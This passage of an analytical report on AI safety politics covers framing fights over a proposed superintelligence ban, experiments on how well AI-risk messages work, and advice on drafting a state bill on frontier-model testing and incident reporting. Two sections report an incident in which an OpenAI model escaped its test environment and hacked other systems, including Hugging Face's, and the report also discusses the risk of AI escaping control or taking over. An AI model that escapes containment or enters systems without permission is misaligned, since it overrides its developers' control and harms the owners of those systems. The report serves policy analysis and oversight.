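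Some of the sponsors' language is misleading in the other direction. Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Someone who heard only that description and the bill's name would expect it to outlaw a future machine and leave existing ones alone. The sponsors did not hide the pause or their view of current models, but the ban on precursor traits goes further than the name suggests. It could also outlaw assistants that people already use at work, and some supporters of a ban on superintelligence might feel differently if they knew that.

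There is no policy outcome yet that can be attributed to either frame. Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, so its failure would not be evidence that it failed because of the word "criminalise". In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. Reason points out that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need new drafting.

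### "Surrendering human free will"

On November 25, 2026, Axios published a story headlined "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". In the text of *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) made the narrower claim that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mills attributed the fear about free will to critics, who called handing over such power a slippery slope.

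The narrower claim has some support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had predicted in 2024 that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. The report of a wider consensus among some employees relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check it.

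The headline was misleading because none of this amounts to wanting people to give up free will. A passenger in a self-driving car lets a machine make safety decisions but can still choose where to go. The error matters because many people who would accept the car would object to giving up their free will.

Amodei called the suggestion "absurd" that same day and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. The distinction is useful but does not cover everything he had said, because an AI that directs a laboratory's staff is both completing a task and exercising authority over people. Axios stood by its report, and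 The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without building anything different. He had a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell products that automate complex work, and Castro observes that the executives' stated positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei says he opposes one too. A slogan that every company can endorse does not help a legislator determine which decisions an AI system should be allowed to make without a person's approval.

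## What do experiments show about communicating AI risk?

Warnings about AI make people more worried and sometimes slightly more supportive of regulation, but there is much less evidence that they lead people to act. Messages about jobs, children and the environment perform much better than messages about human extinction when researchers compare them. But almost every experiment presents only one side of the argument, so we cannot tell from the results which message would still work after an opponent replied.

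The studies are easy to misread because they measured different things, such as worry about a harm, support for a rule against it, willingness to sign a petition, and actually signing one. A person can show any of these without showing the next.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They shared a common fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms such as biased software and misinformation.

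*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the experiments in 2024 and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

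The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

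This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about how governments and funders divide their time and money, because a survey respondent can rate both risks highly, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to examine.

### Worry changes more than policy views

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 American adults. Some read a short text comparing AI's energy use with that of whole countries, some read one describing how AI could save energy, and some read no text.

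On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5.4 points. Even that small effect is uncertain, because the researchers had predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test. With an ordinary two-sided test, the effect would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

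Making the danger sound closer doesn't seem to help much either. In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants given any of these dates were slightly more worried about losing jobs than those given none, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. A two-year forecast might be easier to believe now that AI can do much more of people's work.

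The largest of these experiments also concerned jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, funded mostly by the Italian province of Bolzano, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about AI, automation and the economy. The optimistic politician promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, and the balanced one described both good and bad effects and promised to do both. The table shows the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene and the share willing to sign one of three petitions, which took the same positions.

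| Statement | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one. A warning about jobs increased demand for government action but not the number of people willing to sign anything, which should worry campaigners more.

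Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views.

### Which harms move people most?

Two studies have ranked AI harms by how well they might mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press for AI regulation. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by contacting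 a representative.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial measuring how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. The results below come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to lead with nearer-term harms.

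| Harm | Rank in the US test | Score in the British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st of 6 | 58 |
| Children | 2nd of 6 | Not tested |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | 6th of 6 | 14 |

Extinction did badly in both countries, despite the different methods, but neither result shows that the message has no effect. The American study made people rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if people found all of them persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower a theme's overall result, as happened to mental health. Extinction came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the weakest in every demographic group.

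The British scores are also relative, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post does not give separate figures for each harm. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the share who signed would have to differ by about six percentage points between two groups for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

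Anger was also the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. The lab had already named anger as the first ingredient of a successful movement in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). It registered the trial's plan in advance, so this belief is less likely to have shaped the analysis. But the lab randomised what people read, not what they felt, and people inclined to sign petitions may also get angry more easily.

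### Why the rankings disagree

The two studies differ mainly in which messages ranked highest, partly because the American test had no environmental messages and the British trial had none about children. The British trial also took place when opposition to data centres was getting a lot of press.

People can also worry about something without thinking that politics can fix it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That could explain why the jobs message did so well when people compared messages, but fell well behind the environmental one in the British trial. It also fits the finding that the pessimistic jobs statement did not make more people willing to sign.

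People are not very good at predicting which messages will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that Ganga Shreedhar and colleagues tested climate adverts on 350,000 people. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent adverts that told people what to do worked better. The American ranking of AI messages relies entirely on people's judgement of what is compelling, so it could be wrong in the same way.

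The environment's first-place ranking also warrants some caution, because Brodeur and colleagues found that an environmental message changed beliefs about AI far more than support for regulation. The two results are compatible if the message mostly motivates people who already want rules, but neither study tested that.

### A definition that reassures people

The FrameWorks Institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on language. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that they define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then explain that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases in society, and appeal to justice.

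FrameWorks tested these ideas in three surveys of 7,867 American adults, along with interviews and focus groups. Several of the messages helped people understand that AI can be biased and that biased systems can harm minorities. But all the messages were about what AI is and how it can be biased, so the surveys can't show whether messages about bias work better than messages about jobs or extinction. The surveys also ran from July 2022 to March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot.

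FrameWorks considers it an advantage that its definition makes fears of an AI takeover less prominent. People who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured when they learned that it is not conscious. There may be good reasons to think a takeover unlikely, but a lack of consciousness is not one of them, because an AI system could escape its developers' control without being conscious. Like "death tax", the definition can be defended word by word and still leave people with a belief that the evidence does not support.

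A more basic problem is that one of the sample messages appears to garble a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. In the message, health insurers' software labels patients with low past spending as high risk and so denies them care. In the original case, the software treated low spending as a sign of good health, so Black patients seemed to need less extra care than white patients who were equally ill. Opponents could easily discredit a campaigner who used the FrameWorks version.

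### What happens when opponents reply?

None of these studies is quite a competitive message test, in which people see a message together with the other side's best reply. This is their biggest weakness as a guide to legislative fights, because framing effects are usually much smaller when a rival frame is present.

Among the large studies, Battiston and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a warning about AI against opposition. Its balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement, so roughly 60% of the effect remained when people also read about the benefits. But in the balanced statement, one politician made both arguments and promised something to everyone, whereas a real opponent would attack the proposal.

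*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, did include an opposing script. In focus groups held in July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious does not give the number of participants or their scores, so its findings are best treated as ideas to test.

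Participants did not believe much of the opposing script, which promised huge improvements in health, food production and the economy. But its arguments were weak, as Engagious acknowledges, and earlier research found that weak frames rarely persuade anyone. The script also praised AI without answering the case for particular safety rules. A harder test would have a credible speaker argue that the rules would crush start-ups or help China. Some of the conservative men were already worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

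In the first round, the safety script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and there was no control group, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that messages about extinction may do badly partly because people usually have to take a prediction on trust.

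### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

People who want to lead with nearer harms argue that safety laws need organised public support, because industry lobbyists usually win when nobody else is paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction cannot build that support because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are reasonable, but they come from general psychology, and the message test did not measure whether any of them caused the low ranking.

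Events offer some support. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a less convincing comparison. About 300 people joined the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the signers may have lived near the site.

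The post also claims the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the foundation's research in describing that concern as steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, so the claim that extinction warnings are backfiring needs better evidence.

The other side's first objection is that people who want to stop superintelligence because it might kill everyone, but campaign only about water or chatbots, mislead the public about the campaign's purpose. Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres has this problem, and opponents can fairly criticise it for that.

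Their second objection is that a campaign tends to get only the rules it asks for. A ban on companion chatbots for children would not affect a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research, and a town that rejects a data centre may send it to another town. The author replies that narrow laws can grow, as Britain's Online Safety Act did. The Act followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who died after seeing harmful content online, and now covers far more than the harm that prompted it. A law on chatbots might similarly introduce testing and incident reporting that regulators could extend to frontier models. The author admits that this is the least proven part of the argument.

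Politicians are also an audience for these messages. The post acknowledges that ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used the extinction message to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A politician who has an hour with an expert can ask questions, unlike someone reading an advert. Extinction may also be worth discussing even if it wins few supporters. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

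Campaigners can use both messages, and much of this dispute is about which should come first. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction does not make people care less about other harms. Engagious had the most success when it began with jobs, children and privacy, then moved on to the real incident, and raised catastrophe last.

Whether a campaign should lead with present harms or future catastrophe probably depends on the proposal. Engagious found that participants supported measures such as incident reporting and a "kill switch" whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules can honestly lead with harms that have already happened. A campaign to ban superintelligence can't honestly do that, because the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason for the ban.

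## How can an AI safety proposal be drafted and presented to withstand a hostile frame?

A sponsor can remove the words that make a hostile frame partly true, prepare short answers to attacks that have no basis in the text, and plan what to do if the bill runs into trouble. Good drafting does not guarantee that a provision will survive, as the House's amended counselling provision showed in 2009.

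Some of the steps below have experiments behind them, some have only examples from past debates, and two rest on judgement alone.

| Step | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List the worst attacks | Nobody has tested how well sponsors predict them | Judgement alone |
| Find the words behind each attack | McCaughey's claims each matched something in section 1233 | Cases |
| Change the text where an attack has a point | SB 53 became law after such changes; the counselling provision did not | Cases, mixed |
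| Prepare one-sentence answers | Corrections reduce false beliefs for a few weeks | Experiments |
| Choose a name and description early | Names have moved support by three to seven points; first frames affect what people read next | Experiments and one pair of Swiss votes |
| Recruit defenders whom opponents trust | Tests on the HPV vaccine and "death panels" | Experiments, not conclusive |
| Decide which parts may be dropped | No direct evidence | Judgement alone |
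| Keep a second venue ready | Medicare eventually paid for counselling through a regulation | Cases |
| Test messages against a reply | Rival frames shrink framing effects | Experiments |

### A clause that invites attack

Suppose a state senator wants the largest AI developers to test their models before release, report serious incidents and face penalties for knowingly lying about either. A first draft might read:

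> **Sec. 4. Certification of advanced AI.**
>
> (a) The developer of an advanced AI model shall carry out all appropriate testing to ensure that the model is safe, and shall certify its safety to the Office before release.
>
> (b) The developer shall immediately report any safety incident to the Office.
>
> (c) A developer that makes a false or inaccurate statement under this section, or otherwise fails to comply, is subject to a fine of up to $10 million, imprisonment for up to one year, or both.

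A friendly reader would probably guess what the senator meant, so the senator's staff should write down the worst things an opponent could plausibly say about the draft, each in one sentence. The list should include attacks from people who want stricter rules. The staff should then look for wording in the draft that supports each attack. Someone who dislikes the bill may well do this better than the people who wrote it.

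| Attack | Words behind it | Does it have a point? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coders will go to jail for honest mistakes." | "Inaccurate", "imprisonment" | Yes | Penalise only knowing falsehoods, and remove the prison sentence |
| "A student who tweaks a model will have to report to the state." | "Developer", "advanced AI model" | Yes | Define both by size |
| "Nobody can prove AI is safe, so this is a ban." | "Ensure that the model is safe" | Yes | Require tests for named dangers |
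| "Officials will decide which AI you can use." | "Certify", "before release" | Partly | Replace certification with publication |
| "Every chatbot error will be a state emergency." | "Any safety incident", "immediately" | Yes | Define incidents and allow 72 hours |
| "Companies will mark their own homework." | "The developer shall carry out" | Yes | Make them publish results and disclose any outside testing |
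| "This hands the AI race to China." | None | It is a forecast | Prepare an answer |

The weak draft gives the Office no power to refuse a certificate, but "certify" and "before release" together sound like a permit. The rewritten text of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has a similar weakness. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the developer does not have to meet a safety standard to file it. An opponent could still call this requirement a licence to build AI and be partly right. A plain duty to file the statement, with a fine for not filing, would have collected the same information and given opponents less to attack.

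### The revised clause

> **Sec. 4. Testing and incident reporting for the largest AI models.**
>
> (a) *Testing.* Before a large frontier developer releases a frontier model, it shall test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe or could escape the developer's control. It shall publish a summary of the tests, their results and any part outsiders played in the testing.
>
> (b) *Incidents.* A large frontier developer shall report a serious incident to the Office within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe the incident occurred. It may correct the report later.
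>
> (c) *False statements.* A large frontier developer may not make a statement of material fact in a document under this section if an employee responsible for the document knows the statement is false. An honest mistake does not violate this subsection.
>
> (d) *Penalty.* A court may order a large frontier developer that violates this section to pay a civil penalty of up to 1% of its revenue in the preceding calendar year, depending on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General may bring the case. A violation of this section is not a crime.
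>
> (e) *Limits.* This section does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe, to get the state's approval before releasing a model, or to shut down copies that other people control. It does not apply to a university's academic research.
>
> (f) *Definitions.* "Catastrophe" means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large frontier developer" means an organisation that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. "Serious incident" means a catastrophe to which a frontier model materially contributed, the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an event in which a frontier model escapes its developer's control and enters someone else's computers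 without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The revised draft makes the penalty for false statements depend on what any employee responsible for the document knew, so a company can't escape it by keeping its executives uninformed. A piece in Capitol Weekly advises drafters of criminal laws to specify the required state of mind with a word such as "willful" or "knowing", and the same precaution makes sense for a civil penalty.

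California protects honest mistakes differently. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". New York's rewritten text has the same exemption and omits the word "knowingly", which appears in the National Law Review's account of the RAISE Act. The California wording covers more, because a company that published a false claim without checking it might struggle to show it acted reasonably. A "knowingly" standard is easier to defend in one sentence, since the penalty is for lying, but it lets careless falsehoods go unpunished.

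The threshold for coverage needs as much care as the penalty. The UK Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Legislative drafting* (2026) works through an invented duty on businesses to report sales of carbonated pineapple drinks. The drafter in the example notices that the small-business exemption depends on turnover in the same year as the duty, so a business might not know at the start of the year whether the law applied to it. Using the preceding year's revenue, as both state laws do, avoids this problem. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the law by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue. The university exemption matters because many universities take in more than $500 million a year.

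The same drafter asks whether a maximum penalty of £2,000 is enough, since a large business might prefer to pay it and ignore the duty. That penalty is 0.2% of turnover for a business at the £1 million threshold. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is also 0.2% of revenue for a company at its $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The revised clause therefore uses a percentage of revenue. But 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion, so an opponent could truthfully warn of "a billion-dollar fine for a late form". Because the revision creates this new line of attack, subsection (d) ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the staff should repeat the whole exercise on every new draft.

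Subsection (e) has a precedent in the House's amended counselling provision, which Piemonte and Hermer praise for stating that "nothing in this section shall require" a patient to complete an advance directive. Such a list of limits has to match the rest of the clause exactly. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) discourages purpose statements that merely summarise a bill, because courts may read meaning into any difference between the summary and the operative text, and a careless list of limits carries the same risk. The limits should also sit close to the duty. In 2009 supporters of counselling pointed to a disclaimer in section 1401 of the bill, but it covered a different programme and did not dispel the myth.

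Smaller drafting conventions also help. The House drafters use "means" for a definition that covers only what it lists and "includes" for one that can cover more, so defining "serious incident" with "means" prevents an opponent from claiming that the term extends to every software bug. The Office of the Federal Register advises against "provided, however" because it usually produces long, unintelligible sentences. Anyone defending the proposal also needs exceptions short enough to read aloud.

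### Answering what the text cannot prevent

Each answer should fit in one sentence and point to a subsection that a reporter can check. The senator could answer the jail claim by saying, "Under subsection (d) a violation is not a crime, and subsection (c) protects honest mistakes." The senator should not promise that nobody could ever go to jail, because other laws against fraud would still apply.

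No wording in the clause supports the claim about China. The senator can fairly answer that the clause calls for tests and a published summary, and that the largest developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature found when it passed SB 53. The senator should not promise that America will keep its lead, since that forecast would also be overconfident.

Some attacks deserve a concession, such as the objection that companies would still run their own tests under the revised clause. Outsiders could read and criticise the results, but that is less than an independent audit would provide.

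### The name, the defenders and the fallback

The title "Certification of advanced AI" would misleadingly suggest a licence to opponents and a guarantee to everyone else. The revised title is dull but describes the duties. It could also matter in court, because titles and headings can help explain what a law means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. The senator should use the same description from the first announcement: "The largest AI companies must test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers, publish the results, and tell the state within three days if something goes seriously wrong."

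Before settling on that sentence, the staff should find out what people think it means. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues recommend this in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. In their method, researchers hold open-ended interviews about a hazard, compare the answers with what experts know, and write the message to fill the gaps that matter for people's decisions. Twenty interviews about this clause might show that most people assume a model has to pass the tests.

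The best defender for each point is someone the likely critics already trust. A founder of a small AI company could explain that the clause exempts start-ups with little revenue, and a former prosecutor could explain the penalty. An endorsement from a large AI company shows that the rules are workable, but it also supports the charge that the company wrote them for its own benefit. Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three trade groups had taken the position "oppose unless amended", which is more useful to a sponsor than outright opposition because the sponsor can negotiate with them over particular words.

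The senator should privately rank the parts of the clause before that negotiation begins. Past bargains suggest which parts will come under pressure. The Assembly committee reports that SB 53 lost its independent audits and that its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's law lost its audits too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In this clause, the percentage penalty could become a fixed maximum and 72 hours could become a week, but the ban on knowing falsehoods should stay, because the published results are of little use if companies can lie in them.

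The ranking has to last beyond the final vote. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act became law on March 27, 2026, more than three months after the governor signed the original bill, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

If the legislature drops the clause, the state might still require testing and reporting in its own contracts for AI. House drafters ask sponsors to consider at the outset whether existing law already allows what they want. But acting outside the legislature has its own procedures, and the White House said it withdrew the 2010 counselling rule because one had been skipped.

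### Testing a message against an opponent's reply

A competitive message test would show the senator whether a message still helps once people have heard the attack. All participants read a neutral summary of the clause and the same strong attack, preferably one written by a real opponent. A randomly chosen group also reads the campaign's message, placed at random before or after the attack. Everyone then rates their support for the clause from 1 to 7 and answers a few factual questions, such as whether a developer could go to prison under it.

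The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect the test should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a message with no effect would produce an apparent effect in one test in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

Detecting an effect of 0.18, Amsalem and Zoizner's average for attitudes when a rival frame is present, takes about 484 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.11, their average for behaviour, takes about 1,300. Comparing two messages with the same attack-only group raises the risk that at least one will appear to work by chance. Tightening the significance level to 2.5% for each message corrects for this and raises the sample needed for attitudes to about 590 per group.

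Even 1,300 is too few if the behaviour is rare. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 3% of people signed a petition. An effect of 0.11 would raise that to about 3.8%, and detecting the difference would take roughly 7,500 people per group.

The campaign should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. With 484 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way. If the estimated effect is below about 0.05, the test rules out an effect of 0.18 and the campaign should reject the message. If the estimate is above about 0.13, the message probably helps. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the campaign should not report it as a success.

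The campaign should also reject a message that leaves more people with a false belief about the clause, however much support it wins. A test of this size can reliably detect a rise of about nine percentage points in a belief that half the public holds, but it could miss smaller rises. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much of the effect lasts. To allow for 30% of them not returning, the campaign needs to start with about 690 people per group. The test doesn't measure how legislators will react, so the senator should also ask undecided colleagues which attack worries them most.

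### Won't well-funded opponents just invent something?

Opponents might misdescribe a proposal even if its text is clear. According to Brookings, early versions of SB 1047 unambiguously limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control, but opponents misdescribed it anyway. Brookings also thinks the false claim that developers would have to guarantee safety probably helped get the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard removed.

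Careful drafting is still worthwhile because some critics argue in good faith. The founder who fears prison and the professor who fears for student projects may drop their objections once the text protects them, which leaves the invented claim with fewer respectable supporters. Nobody has measured how many votes this wins, but it takes little effort, and most of the changes would improve the clause even if nobody attacked it. When an invented claim succeeds anyway, the senator has to rely on the fallback plan.

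### Does the narrower clause still do anything?

Some amendments barely weaken a bill while others remove much of its purpose, so for each one the senator should name a real or realistic case that the clause would no longer cover. The protection for honest mistakes exempts only companies that told the truth as they understood it. The revenue threshold exempts more, including a new company that has billions from investors but few sales. The senator has accepted that gap to protect start-ups and should admit it.

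A small change to the definition of an incident can do real damage. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The Assembly committee lists this limit among the changes made to address opposition. The escape of the OpenAI model that left its test environment and hacked other systems would probably not have counted. Subsection (f) covers such escapes "whether or not anyone is hurt", because regulators need to hear about near misses before a disaster happens. If opponents insist on removing those words, the senator may do better to withdraw the reporting duty and try another venue.

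Another worry, raised in the discussion under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, is that punishing false statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to say less about it. A ban on lying alone would have that weakness, but subsection (a) of the revised clause also requires developers to publish their tests and results, so silence would violate it too.

### Is preparing messages a form of manipulation?

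Message testing shows which messages persuade people, and the most persuasive one may be false. Before testing a message, the campaign should therefore check it with the same three questions used to identify a misleading frame in an opponent's message.

A reasonable listener who heard the slogan "No powerful AI without a safety test" would think that a dangerous model could not go on sale. But under the revised clause, a developer could release a model that did badly in every test, as long as it published the results. Some supporters would think much less of the bill if they knew that, so the slogan fails, while "Test it and publish the results" passes.

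The same standard applies to warnings. The senator may tell voters that a future model could help someone cause a catastrophe, but not that it will unless the clause passes. Admitting uncertainty probably reduces trust less than campaigners fear. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range with a statistic reduced people's trust in it only slightly.

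An accuracy check does not remove every objection, because a campaign that tests five true messages and uses the most persuasive one is still choosing which considerations the public hears about. Every political speaker makes that choice, but a campaign with a research budget makes it more effectively. If the campaign published its test results and gave every audience the same account of what the clause does, critics could see what it had emphasised and left out.

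If only the misleading slogan survives the test, the senator has two honest options. One is to change the clause to make the slogan true, here by banning the release of models that fail, and defend the stricter bill. The other is to campaign with the accurate message and accept less support.
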